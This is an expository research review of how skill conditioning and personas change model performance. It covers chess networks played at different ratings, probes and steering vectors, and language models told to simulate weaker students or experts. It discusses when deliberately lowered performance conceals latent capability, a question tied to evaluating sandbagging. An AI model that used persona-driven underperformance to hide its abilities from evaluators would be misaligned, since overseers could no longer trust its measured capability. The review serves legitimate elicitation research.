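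Chess players have ratings, and an engine such as Stockfish can grade their moves. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary language it is hard to measure a speaker's proficiency or the knowledge that a question requires. Some chess networks take a player's rating as an input, which is called skill conditioning. Researchers can give such a network the same position twice, once with a beginner's rating and once with an expert's. Because the board and the weights are identical, any difference in the activations must come from the rating. The rating acts as a persona prompt, and each rating sets up a different character.

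### Setting a network's strength

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the usual ways of weakening a chess engine don't make it play like people of a given rating. The paper introduced the original Maia programs, which use a separate network for each rating, so we can't learn anything about what the strongest network can do from the weakest one's mistakes.

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with a single network that covers eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They trained it to predict the moves people made, including mistakes, in 169 million online games.

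Maia-2 first converts the board into a set of features, without any information about the players. Two transformer blocks then combine these features through attention, which determines how much each feature draws on the others. The model first uses the rating here, to change those proportions. An output layer, the same for every rating, then scores each possible move.

A network's rating input can be set higher than the network is able to play. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) had their network, Allie, play thousands of online games against people, with its rating input set to match each opponent. Allie performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, but at only 2136 against players rated around 2500. Always choosing the most likely move, with the input fixed at 2500, raised the latter figure to 2260. Allie reached 2528 only when the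 researchers let it search through possible continuations before moving, which takes more computation. The input therefore worked well for making Allie play below its own level but couldn't raise its play above that level.

### The same facts at every rating

Jiao and colleagues studied Maia-2 on about 1.15 million positions. In each one, the network blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating, and keeps choosing that move at every rating above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

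The network finds all of these moves at the highest rating, so its play as a beginner understates its ability. The experiment is meant to explain the blunders. At a low rating, the network might represent the position less fully, like a beginner who doesn't notice that a knight is under attack. Or it might represent the attack but fail to act on it.

The researchers looked for an answer with linear probes, which are classifiers that detect one fact from a network's activations. After each transformer block, they summarised Maia-2's activations as 1,024 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the fact as true if the total is above a threshold. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on positions where they already know whether the fact is true. A probe can do very little computation, so if it is accurate, the network has probably already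 put the fact into an easily readable form.

Jiao and colleagues trained probes for 172 chess concepts. Most (128) concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others concern king safety, pins, and forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. A program can tell whether each concept is present from the current board alone. Half of the test positions for each concept contained it, so guessing would have scored 50%.

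The probes averaged about 96% accuracy after both blocks at every rating. For a typical concept, accuracy varied across ratings with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Even those trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the rating only slightly changes how the network represents these facts.

Part of this stability probably comes from Maia-2's design. Its first stage computes features of the board without using the rating, and each transformer block adds to its input instead of replacing it. A fact that is readable before the rating enters is therefore likely to remain readable afterwards.

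The choice of concepts matters too. In a few earlier probes of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that the rating made no difference to how well they could read whether the player had two bishops or could capture the queen. Both of these are among the 172 concepts. But Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position was easier to read at higher ratings. That evaluation depends on what is likely to happen next, which the 172 concepts leave out.

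In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela, a strong chess network, internally represents future best moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. A low-rated run could lose this kind of information even if all of Jiao and colleagues' probes stayed accurate.

### Getting the best move out of a beginner's run

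If the network still represents the threat in the low-rated run, it may be possible to get the right move from that run. Jiao and colleagues tried this in two ways.

They first retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2% of its weights. They trained a separate version of the layer for each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, and each version learned to pick the best move from the network's activations at all eleven ratings. Such a layer can only weigh and add up the numbers it receives, so it can't carry out a long calculation that the earlier layers didn't do.

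They also tried amplifying parts of the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then found the features that best indicated each concept, multiplied them by factors of 2 to 20, and used Maia-2's own output layer to choose a move from the result.

The table gives the share of new positions in which each method led to the best move.

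| Rating | Original Maia-2 | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The lowest band combines two of Maia-2's rating categories. The researchers chose positions where the network always blunders at ratings below 1100, so the 14.4% comes entirely from the category just above.

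Retraining removed most of the gap between weak and strong play. At the ratings where Maia-2 had originally gone wrong, it reduced the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. Amplifying the concept features had a smaller effect, which amplifying random features didn't reproduce. The probes' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the amplification seems to have changed how Maia-2 used the facts without making them much easier to read.

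### Did retraining recover the move or teach it?

A retrained layer might have learned to play well instead of bringing out something the network already had. In one of two checks on this in *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues tested each new layer on positions chosen for other concepts. It did worse on average than the original layer at every band from 1200 up, so the new layers had not simply become stronger players in general.

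The second check used new layers trained only on activations from the highest rating. At ratings below 1200, these layers still found the best move in 80.0% of positions. The original output layer picks the best move from the expert's activations but a blunder from the beginner's. The new layers usually pick the best move from both, so the beginner's activations must retain most of the information these layers use.

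However, both checks may give the network a hint about what matters in a position. The researchers trained and tested each layer on positions that contained its concept, where the best move dealt with it and the beginner's blunder did not. For example, a layer trained on threats to the piece on e4 can learn to favour moves that rescue or defend that piece, which alone rules out most legal moves. Choosing the right layer for a position therefore gives the network a hint about which problem to address, as a tester might by adding one to a prompt. Amplifying the features for a threat gives a similar hint. The poor results on other concepts suggest that the hint matters, since no single retrained layer made the beginner play well in general.

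Accuracy after training can't show whether fine-tuning brought out a latent ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that it can rise in the same way in either case. Bringing out an ability that is already present may take very little data, so it would help to know how quickly the new layers improved with more examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that training on worked examples only brings out existing abilities. Good enough examples may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

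Maia-2 as a whole can find the best move, because raising the rating produces it without any retraining. It remains uncertain how much of the solution the network had worked out on the low-rated run. For simple threats, the result supports the fairly strong claim that the network's activations at a beginner's rating contained enough information for a linear layer to find the right move, provided the layer was given the kind of threat to deal with.

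### Deeper layers at higher ratings

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) found that a higher rating changes where in a network the important computation happens. Litman studied a 23-million-weight version of Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. This version has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which move information between squares of the board.

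Maia-3 represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong:

eₖ = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

The blend is 86% weak and 14% strong at a rating of 700, and half and half at 2500. The network receives this blend with every square of the board, so unlike in Maia-2, the rating can influence the computation from the first layer.

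Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the score of a particular move. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, gives the typical depth of the heads that matter. Suppose only two heads matter, and removing the one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, while removing the one in layer 6 changes it by 0.2. The average depth is (2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2)/0.8, or 3. If the deeper head's effect grows to 0.6 and the other's stays the same, the average rises to 4.

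The main test used forks that attack the king and queen at once, which usually win the queen. Litman kept only positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at all 19 ratings tested. From a rating of 700 to 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The average rose at each of the 18 steps between ratings. In these positions, the weak and strong characters choose the same correct move, but the network arrives at it somewhat differently.

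Early computation seems to persist at high ratings. One head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times more influential on knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. Litman suggests that the early head does basic work for every kind of fork, and that more specialised heads later in the network are added at higher ratings.

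The shift doesn't seem to come only from the network's growing confidence in a good move, because the average depth of blunders also increased, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely as the rating rose. A method that doesn't remove any heads gave a similar result. At higher ratings, the fork's score reached 75% of its final value at a later layer. However, the depth doesn't measure how many moves the network looks ahead, because puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts.

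Removing heads can show where a computation matters without showing what it does. Litman reports misreading one head in a smaller Maia-3 this way in an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026). Removing the head hurt performance on knight forks far more than removing any other head in its layer, so it looked like a fork detector. Further tests showed that it had almost no effect on pawn forks and that one of its main effects was to suppress pointless knight moves. The evidence that deeper heads matter more at higher ratings is therefore stronger than any account of what those heads do.

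Deeper computation plausibly goes with stronger play. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) read out the moves another chess network would have chosen at each layer and found that playing strength rose steadily with each layer.

### An ability in the weights and a computation on a run

Jiao and colleagues found little change inside the network as the rating rose, while Litman found a systematic change. These results are compatible because a probe only tests whether a fact can be read from the network, and the network can do more with the same readable facts at higher ratings.

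A network can have an ability in its weights without using it on a given run, because what it computes depends on its input. Maia-3 has the same weights at a rating of 700 as at 2500, and raising the rating is enough to bring out the stronger play. Similarly, a network that can multiply 4,827 by 3,659 by writing out the working keeps that ability when told to play a child who blurts out a guess, but it may never compute 43,443, the first line of the working. If it doesn't, a probe can't find that number in the activations, and a new output layer can't use it to reach the product.

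On this account, a network playing at a low rating still represents the basic facts about the board and carries out the early steps, but relies less on the specialised work of later layers. In Maia-2, this seems to be enough for a simple rescue, such as moving a threatened piece, but it might not be enough for a sacrifice whose benefit comes four moves later. Even if the network can find such a sacrifice when playing at a high rating, that alone doesn't mean the move can be recovered when it plays at a low one.

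The two experiments are also hard to compare. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the rating changes the move, while Litman's main test used positions where it doesn't. Maia-2 also treats all ratings below 1100 as one category, but more than half of the shift for knight forks in Maia-3 happens between 700 and 1100. From 1100 to 2000, roughly the range that Maia-2 distinguishes, Litman's steps add up to a shift of only about 0.1 to 0.3 layers. Even this comparison is approximate, because Maia-2 learned from rapid games and Maia-3 from faster blitz games, and the two are rated separately.

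Running both kinds of test on one network would be more informative. Researchers could train probes for the opponent's best reply at each layer of Maia-3 and compare the results at ratings of 700 and 2500. They could also copy the output of the deeper heads from the strong run into the weak one and see whether that restores the better move. If it did, the weak run was probably missing a computation. If a probe could detect the best move in the weak run, the network had probably computed it and then output a different move.

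### A network that works out how good the players are

Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the rating as a separate input, whereas a language model often has to infer a speaker's ability from the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had already studied chess networks that had only text to work from. Karvonen trained two small networks to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games, without giving them ratings or rules.

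To test whether the networks had learned to estimate the players' skill anyway, Karvonen trained probes to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained copy with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so some of that accuracy came from information that a probe can read even from an untrained network. The higher accuracy on the trained network suggests that it had learned to estimate skill because doing so helps to predict the next move.

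Karvonen then used this estimate to change how the network played. Subtracting the average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players gives a direction in the space of activations, called a skill vector. Adding this vector to the network's activations should make it continue the game as though the players were better, and subtracting it should make it continue as though they were worse.

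In games against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position, adding the skill vector raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When each game instead began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network continues with weak moves. In support of this, a probe classified 99.4% of the randomly started games as low-skill. The random openings led the network to play like a weak player without any instruction to do so, and someone who tested it only on such boards would have underestimated its ability. The skill vector reversed part of this effect, but it improved play little where the context had not weakened it.

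Unlike a better prompt, a skill vector strictly speaking changes the network. Karvonen notes that permanently adding the vector to some of the network's weights has the same effect. But this changes only about 2,600 of 50 million weights, and the vector comes from the network's own activations during good games. The vector's effect is therefore strong indirect evidence that the original network already had the ability.

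### How far this carries over to language

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) kept the weights of a strong Leela chess network fixed and trained an add-on to adjust its choice of moves based on a written description of the players. The resulting play varied continuously with the rating given in the prompt. But the add-on was trained on human games with known ratings. Nobody has trained a chat model on a comparable scale from ten-year-olds to professors, so its portrayal of a ten-year-old may not correspond to any particular level of ability.

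*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then had language models play historical figures. Prompts, examples in the context and fine-tuning on a persona all changed what the models wrote but had little effect on the probes' output. This is the closest parallel in language to the stable chess concepts in Maia-2. More intensive character training began to change the internal representation of truth as well, most clearly in larger models. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, changed it more than any role-play did. A trained character may therefore differ more deeply from the model's default than a prompted one.

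Language models also have counterparts to the skill vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that adding trained vectors to a model's activations can produce much of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning brings. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a related test in which a base model writes the solution, while a classifier taken from its reasoning-trained version determines when to add vectors that trigger particular reasoning steps. If the combination matches the trained version, the base model could probably already perform those steps, and training mainly taught it when to use them. Researchers have to train the vectors in both cases, so it is again unclear whether the vectors recover an ability the model already had or teach it a new one.

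A model may be unable to use something that researchers can read in its activations. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a direction associated with backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the base model's version of this direction made the reasoning-trained model backtrack, but not the base model. Someone probing the base model might have concluded that it could already backtrack, when it only had a representation that later training used for backtracking.

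The largest difference between the Maia networks and a language model is that the Maia networks choose each move in a single pass, so a low rating can only change what happens within that pass. A language model playing a child can also answer in one line and skip the working that it would write out as a professor, which is a much bigger change than a shift of less than one layer.

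## Characters asked to be less able

Maia-2 had a rating to go by when it imitated weak chess players, but a chat model told to be a ten-year-old has to infer from a few words what the child would get wrong, and then make those mistakes. Several experiments have tested whether models can do this.

### Simulated toddlers

In 2024, Milička and colleagues tested how far below a language model's own abilities its personas could perform. They assumed that personas "cannot surpass the limitations" of their model. In 1,296 conversations, they had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play a child between one and six years old talking to a parent, and tested whether the simulated child understood that other people can have false beliefs.

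In one of their two tests, the parent acts out a story with puppets. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes to the playground, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The parent then asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because that is where the chocolate is. From the age of four, most children realise that Maxi will look in the cupboard.

Older simulated children did better and gave longer, more complex replies. Some prompts stated no age and supplied only about a hundred turns of conversation with a real child, but the models still picked up cues about how able the child should be. Milička and colleagues concluded that language models can play down their abilities to fit a persona.

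GPT-4 didn't always play down its abilities enough. In the story about Maxi, it gave a high proportion of correct answers even when simulating a one-year-old, an effect researchers call hyper-accuracy. One simulated one-year-old gave the right answer in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!", so the model had adjusted the child's speech to the age but not the reasoning.

Another reply made a different mistake. It described the character's limitation correctly but got the resulting answer wrong. The prompt first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children come to understand other people's beliefs, and then to continue the conversation as a child of about two. The child answered "Cupboard!", and the model added a note to justify this, correctly explaining that a two-year-old may not grasp that Maxi doesn't know about the move. But a child who doesn't grasp this would say "drawer", the new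 location.

These tests were probably an easy case, too. They are among the best known in developmental psychology, and Milička and colleagues thought it plausible that the models' training data included them. If so, the data probably also included the answers that children of each age tend to give.

### Fifth-graders who read too well

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones on a test whose results were not common knowledge. In the test, 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six read short texts and gave about 72,000 answers to multiple-choice, true-or-false and tick-box questions about them. The simulation's target was the pupils in half of the classes, who got 68.7% of the answers right. Comparing them with the other half showed how much two groups of real pupils differ.

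The prompt told each of six models to simulate a Norwegian fifth-grader, answering as a typical child of ten or eleven would, and added that the student might not always answer correctly. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference to the scores of the two models that Balog and Bakken tried it on. The spread of scores was also unlike that of real pupils, because nearly every simulated pupil was close to perfect. By the researchers' measure, random guessers, who averaged 37.8%, had a score distribution closer to the real pupils' than any model did.

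To narrow the gap, Balog and Bakken limited what the simulated reader could remember. The model reads the text without seeing the questions and writes down at most four facts. A program then removes the text, and the model answers from its notes. If a question depends on three facts and the notes contain only two of them, the model has to answer without the third, so it doesn't have to pretend to have missed it. The researchers took the number four from psychological estimates of working memory capacity, instead of tuning it to the pupils' scores. In another version, the model sees the question first and notes down the two facts that seem most relevant.

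The table compares these methods. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulated readers and the pupils ranked the questions in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the two orders were unrelated.

| Reader | Distance from the pupils' average (percentage points) | Agreement on which questions are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Other real pupils | 2.6 | 0.85 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.32 |
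| Persona prompt only | 26.9–29.8 | 0.15–0.29 |
| Two facts, noted after seeing the question | 22.6–28.1 | 0.20–0.31 |
| Four facts, noted before seeing the question | 3.1–12.9 | 0.20–0.37 |
| Persona prompt, correct answers spoiled at random | 0.1 | 0.07–0.09 |

Limiting the reader to four facts brought the average much closer to the children's. The results were about as good when the model listed twelve facts and a program kept four at random, so the number of facts seems to matter more than which ones the reader keeps.

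However, the simulated readers didn't struggle with the same questions as the pupils. Most of them agreed with the pupils less than a random guesser did. The guesser's agreement score of 0.32 presumably arises because guessers and children both do badly on tick-box questions, where every box has to be right. The last row shows that a matching average proves little. For two of the models, Balog and Bakken turned correct answers into wrong ones at random until the average fit, and almost all agreement about difficulty disappeared.

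Even with the memory limit, the model still chooses sensible facts, records them accurately and uses an adult's knowledge of language to rule out wrong options. The paper therefore claims only that restricting the amount of information makes the results more like children's, not that the model reads as a child does. The limit seems to work by reducing the information available to the model, not by making it better at playing a child. A professor character with only the same four notes would probably lose many of the same marks.

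Balog and Bakken also told two models to be a below-average reader who gets about two in three questions right. This had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which stayed 27.7 points from the pupils' average, while Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points. The original prompt hadn't specified how often the child should be wrong, so that omission was part of the problem, at least for the Gemini model.

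### Scoring low is the easy part

Other experiments have also found that models perform little worse when told to play less able characters. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, told 21 models to be weak, average or strong students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading and the SAT, a US college admissions test. The role typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Playing a weak student lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 94.6% to 93.9% on the medical questions and raised it from 97.6% to 97.8% on SAT reading and writing. Li and colleagues said little about what a weak student is like because they wanted to see how the models would interpret the idea.

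Models can score much lower, though. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) used 489 questions from a national assessment to place 11 models on the same scale as American pupils, with the average pupil in each grade at the 50th percentile. When told to be an average fourth-grader, Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th in reading, about where random guessing would have put it. The prompt that changed scores most told the model to consider whether an average pupil would get the question right and, if not, to give that pupil's most likely wrong answer, but it didn't always bring scores closer to the average. No combination of model and prompt matched average pupils in both subjects and all three grades.

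Describing the weakness more precisely helps some models. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) gave models a profile of a pupil who lacked particular skills. Claude's accuracy was low on all the missing skills and zero on one. GPT-4o got 38% right on that skill, and DeepSeek kept much of its ability on most of the missing skills. A real child who is weak at something usually gets a few questions right, so a score of zero isn't necessarily a good portrayal.

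Reproducing a particular learner's errors is much harder for a model than getting a low score, which it could do by leaving every answer blank or by finding each right answer and writing a different one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the competence paradox: developers train a model to be broadly capable, and then educators ask it to behave like someone who has learned only part of a subject. A child who has never learned to borrow in subtraction can't use borrowing by accident, but a model playing that child still knows how to borrow.

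Yuan and colleagues set out what a convincing simulation of a learner would need, though they did no experiments. The simulated learner has to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes have to follow from what it supposedly doesn't know, and stay consistent across similar problems and throughout a conversation. It also has to be able to do everything else that a learner at its level can do.

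A simulated third-grader called Raphael shows how demanding it is to play a less able character. He comes from a teacher-training program that Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*. Raphael doesn't know about borrowing, so in every column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one. For 325 − 74, he works out 5 − 4 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5, brings down the 3 and gets 351 instead of 251. For 325 − 30, he should get 315. But he should get 358 − 24 right, because no column needs borrowing. He also knows from memory that 18 − 9 is 9.

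Suppose Raphael takes a test of ten subtractions, five of which need borrowing. He should fail those five and score 50%. A character that fails five problems at random also scores 50%, but has only a 1 in 252 chance of failing the same five. Even then, it would have to give the same wrong answers as him. When a teacher asked the simulated Raphael to take 70 from 120, the model replied "I don't know", but Raphael would have confidently said 150.

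To play Raphael, a network has to identify his mistake and avoid giving the right answer instead. Identifying the mistake should be simple, because the prompt describes it, and applying it shouldn't be hard either, since Raphael's rule is simpler than real subtraction. The more likely obstacle is that training has made correct answers so probable that the network gives them whenever the description influences it less. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) likewise describes the request to play a weak student as a request to suppress knowledge, and reports that models either solve the problem anyway or make an error at a step the learner would get right.

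The prompt for the Norwegian fifth-graders doesn't indicate which of the 750 questions such children find hard or which wrong options attract them. A network could therefore give wrong answers readily and still be poor at predicting which questions the children would miss.

### Errors on request, and errors from records

Models do better when someone asks them for a mistake. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write short Java programs that run but contain exactly one logical error of the kind a student might make. Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing which came from real students and which from Claude Sonnet 4. They concluded that the generated errors were functionally indistinguishable from authentic ones. The generated errors resembled students' errors less on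 problems that had taken students more attempts.

This result is compatible with the failures on reading tests because the tasks differ. The models had to produce one believable error per program, and they could choose a common one. They didn't have to decide which problems a student would get right or keep the same student's errors consistent across programs.

Base models also seem to have learned many typical human errors. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models reproduce common false beliefs and faulty methods, usually less often than people do. The paper also explores a system in which a second model estimates how likely a person of a given background is to know a fact, and accepts the base model's answer with that probability. If the estimate is 30%, the simulated person would use the fact about three times in ten. The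 model playing the person then doesn't have to judge what that person wouldn't know.

*HACHIMI-II* also keeps an explicit record, outside the role-play, of what the learner currently knows, and derives fixed rules for the model's behaviour from it. On three sets of real student data, the distribution of its simulated students' scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real distribution than the best competing method's was.

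Another approach is to train on the mistakes of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the pooled records of many learners, then specialised a copy for each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the copies predicted their player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Maia-2 and 23% for GPT-5.4, which worked from a prompt. Yang and colleagues call a description of someone's competence a "thin" channel for conveying how that person behaves.

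However, each copy is a new network, so its success doesn't show that any prompt could have made the original model play that learner. GPT-5.4's 23% is also hard to interpret, because the model may have been bad at imitating weaker players or may not have understood the positions well enough to predict anyone's move.

### When the right answer slips out

Xu and colleagues use the term competence leakage for cases where a simulated learner shows knowledge or reasoning that its profile rules out. They analysed 3,339 replies by simulated pupils in 130 conversations with human teachers. In one conversation, a teacher asked a simulated pupil called Raphael how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325. Raphael correctly answered 295, although his faulty method gives 315.

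In another, after the teacher asked him a question, he said that he had probably gone wrong by always taking the smaller digit from the larger. A child with this misconception doesn't know it is wrong. Xu and colleagues call such remarks leaked awareness of the error. They count them separately from leaked knowledge and found them less often.

Xu and colleagues chose these conversations because each contained at least one violation of the pupil's profile, so the sample can show what kinds of violation occur but not how common leakage is. Leaked knowledge made up 67% of the violations in Raphael's subtraction lesson, 55% in a science lesson, and 37% in a first-grade lesson on addition. In the addition lesson, leaked knowledge and leaked awareness together made up at most 44%, so most of the violations did not involve excessive competence. Some, for example, involved a pupil failing at something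 the profile said he could do.

For leaks from the subtraction and science lessons, the researchers then asked a model the same question again, with or without the earlier conversation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played the pupils, broke Raphael's profile in 61.7% of runs with the question alone, about 90% with the original conversation, and 70% when it generated its own side of the conversation afresh. In the science lesson, the rate rose from 21.6% for single questions to between 33% and 47% in conversation. Four of the five model configurations leaked least on single questions.

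Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation creates competing demands, because the model has to maintain a misconception while responding helpfully to a teacher who is questioning it. This seems plausible, but the way they chose the cases probably exaggerates the effect. Every case had produced a leak in the middle of a particular conversation, so replaying that conversation restores the conditions that led to the leak, while asking the question alone removes them. The freshly generated conversations are a fairer comparison, and they showed a smaller difference, 8 to 12 percentage points for GPT-5.3-chat. Other language models also did most of the judging. People checked about 200 of the verdicts on which these models largely agreed, and accepted 81% of them.

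Relying on a single question would still be unwise. A character may stay in role for one question but not for twenty, so a tester who asks only one will tend to overestimate how consistently the character fits its description.

### Do more capable models play weak characters better?

Balog and Bakken found that more capable models played children less realistically. As a fifth-grader, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% against 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 98.5% against 97.2% for the smaller Gemini model. Xu and colleagues, however, found that more capable models generally leaked less. In earlier work by Milička and colleagues, GPT-4 followed children's development more closely than GPT-3.5 overall but was also more prone to hyper-accuracy.

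The prompts probably account for much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues propose labelling simulations by how fully they specify what the learner knows, from E0, where nothing is specified, to E4, where data from real learners determines it. "A typical 10–11 year old" is close to E0. It leaves the model to decide what the child can't do, and a model that reads better will miss less if it isn't told what to miss. Raphael's profile spells out his method, his vocabulary and even some of his replies, so playing him largely means following detailed instructions, which more capable models tend to do better.

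Balog and Bakken compared the simulated pupils with real ones, while Xu and colleagues checked replies against a written profile. A model that followed an unrealistic profile perfectly would do well on Xu and colleagues' measure but badly on Balog and Bakken's.

This explanation doesn't account for some results. With the four-fact limit, all the models had the same detailed procedure, yet GPT-5.4 was 12.9 points from the pupils' average and GPT-4o-mini 9.6. Perhaps a stronger model can infer more from four facts. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length slightly reduced leakage on single questions but increased it in conversations, so more reasoning can't be the only thing that helps the more capable models. To settle the matter, someone would have to give the same models both vague and detailed descriptions of the same learners, and score the results against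 real pupils as well as against the descriptions.

### What a weak character's score can mean

Suppose a simulated fifth-grader gets 69% on the Norwegian reading test, almost exactly the real average. That score could arise in any of three ways. The network may be able to score far higher but be portraying a typical child. It may be unable to score above 69% as any character. Or the prompt may have described a very poor reader who should have scored 45%, and the network gave too many correct answers.

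Srivatsa and colleagues tested models in mathematics both with and without the role of an average student. The older model LLaMA2-13B scored at the 53rd percentile without a role and at the 51st as an average eighth-grader, so its own limits probably explain why its portrayal looks nearly perfect. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from the 89th percentile to the 45th as an average fourth-grader, so the description clearly lowered its score. On the same questions, o3-mini stayed at the 98th percentile and so failed to play an average child at all. LLaMA2-13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached similar results for different reasons, which can be seen only by including their scores without a role.

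The comparison has its own weakness. Even without an instruction to underperform, the default character might also fall short of the network's ability, which would lower the score the tester uses as a baseline.

Leaks reveal more about the network than failures do. When Raphael answers 295, he breaks character, but his answer is evidence that the network can subtract 30 from 325. Likewise, a score of 98.5% makes for a poor imitation of a fifth-grader, but it is good evidence that the network can answer nearly all of the questions.

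## Characters asked to be experts

A prompt that begins "You are a world-class physicist" can't raise a network's ability. Like any other character, the physicist can score at most A(b, T), the best score any prompt can reach within the budget. The prompt can therefore improve on the default assistant's score by at most the gap between that score and A(b, T). If the assistant averages 80% on a set of physics problems and the network's ability is 90%, the physicist can score at most 10 points higher than the assistant, but it could score as many as 80 points lower.

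### Early successes

The idea of asking for an expert goes back to models that mainly continued text. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells a story from janus about someone who asked an early GPT model a question and got a poor answer. When the user asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, the reply was good. The blog explains that nothing in the original text suggested a clever speaker would come next, so the model didn't produce one. This is only an anecdote, and the user might have got a better answer just by asking again. But an expert persona can help most with a model that merely continues text, because such a model has no default character whose job is to answer well.

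A physics example from the following year is more impressive but harder to interpret. Van Buren (2023), in *Guided scenarios with simulated expert personae*, asked ChatGPT about a "double slit in time", in which light passes through a single slit that opens twice. The experiment was too recent to be in the training data, and the model replied that the term wasn't standard. Van Buren then had GPT-4 continue a scene in which the physicist Richard Feynman and a colleague based on the mathematician Emmy Noether discuss the experiment at a whiteboard. The characters derived a formula for the interference pattern and wrote code to plot it. Van Buren reports that the plot reproduced the published results, apart from the values of some parameters.

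But the two requests differed in more than their personas. The scene explained what a double slit in time was and suggested the first step of the derivation. Van Buren also wrote several of Noether's lines. When Feynman squared a wave function incorrectly, Van Buren had Noether point out the mistake, and later had her suggest looking at the light's frequencies and letting the slit stay open for more than an instant. So the result shows what GPT-4 could do with a knowledgeable helper, and we can't tell how much the famous names contributed.

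Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, ran a more controlled test. They gave Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Each prompt asked the model which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of expert. The model did better as an expert in the question's own field than as an expert in an unrelated field.

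But the experiment had no condition without a persona, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*. Suppose a physicist character gets 50% of the physics questions right and a historian gets 45%. If the default assistant also gets 50%, the physicist prompt hasn't improved the score, and the historian prompt has lowered it by five percentage points.

Other early work was also encouraging. Kong and colleagues (2024) reported that role-play prompts improved reasoning, including one that told the model to play a coin when answering questions about coin flips. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, but 15 of them tested only OpenAI models, often without saying which ones.

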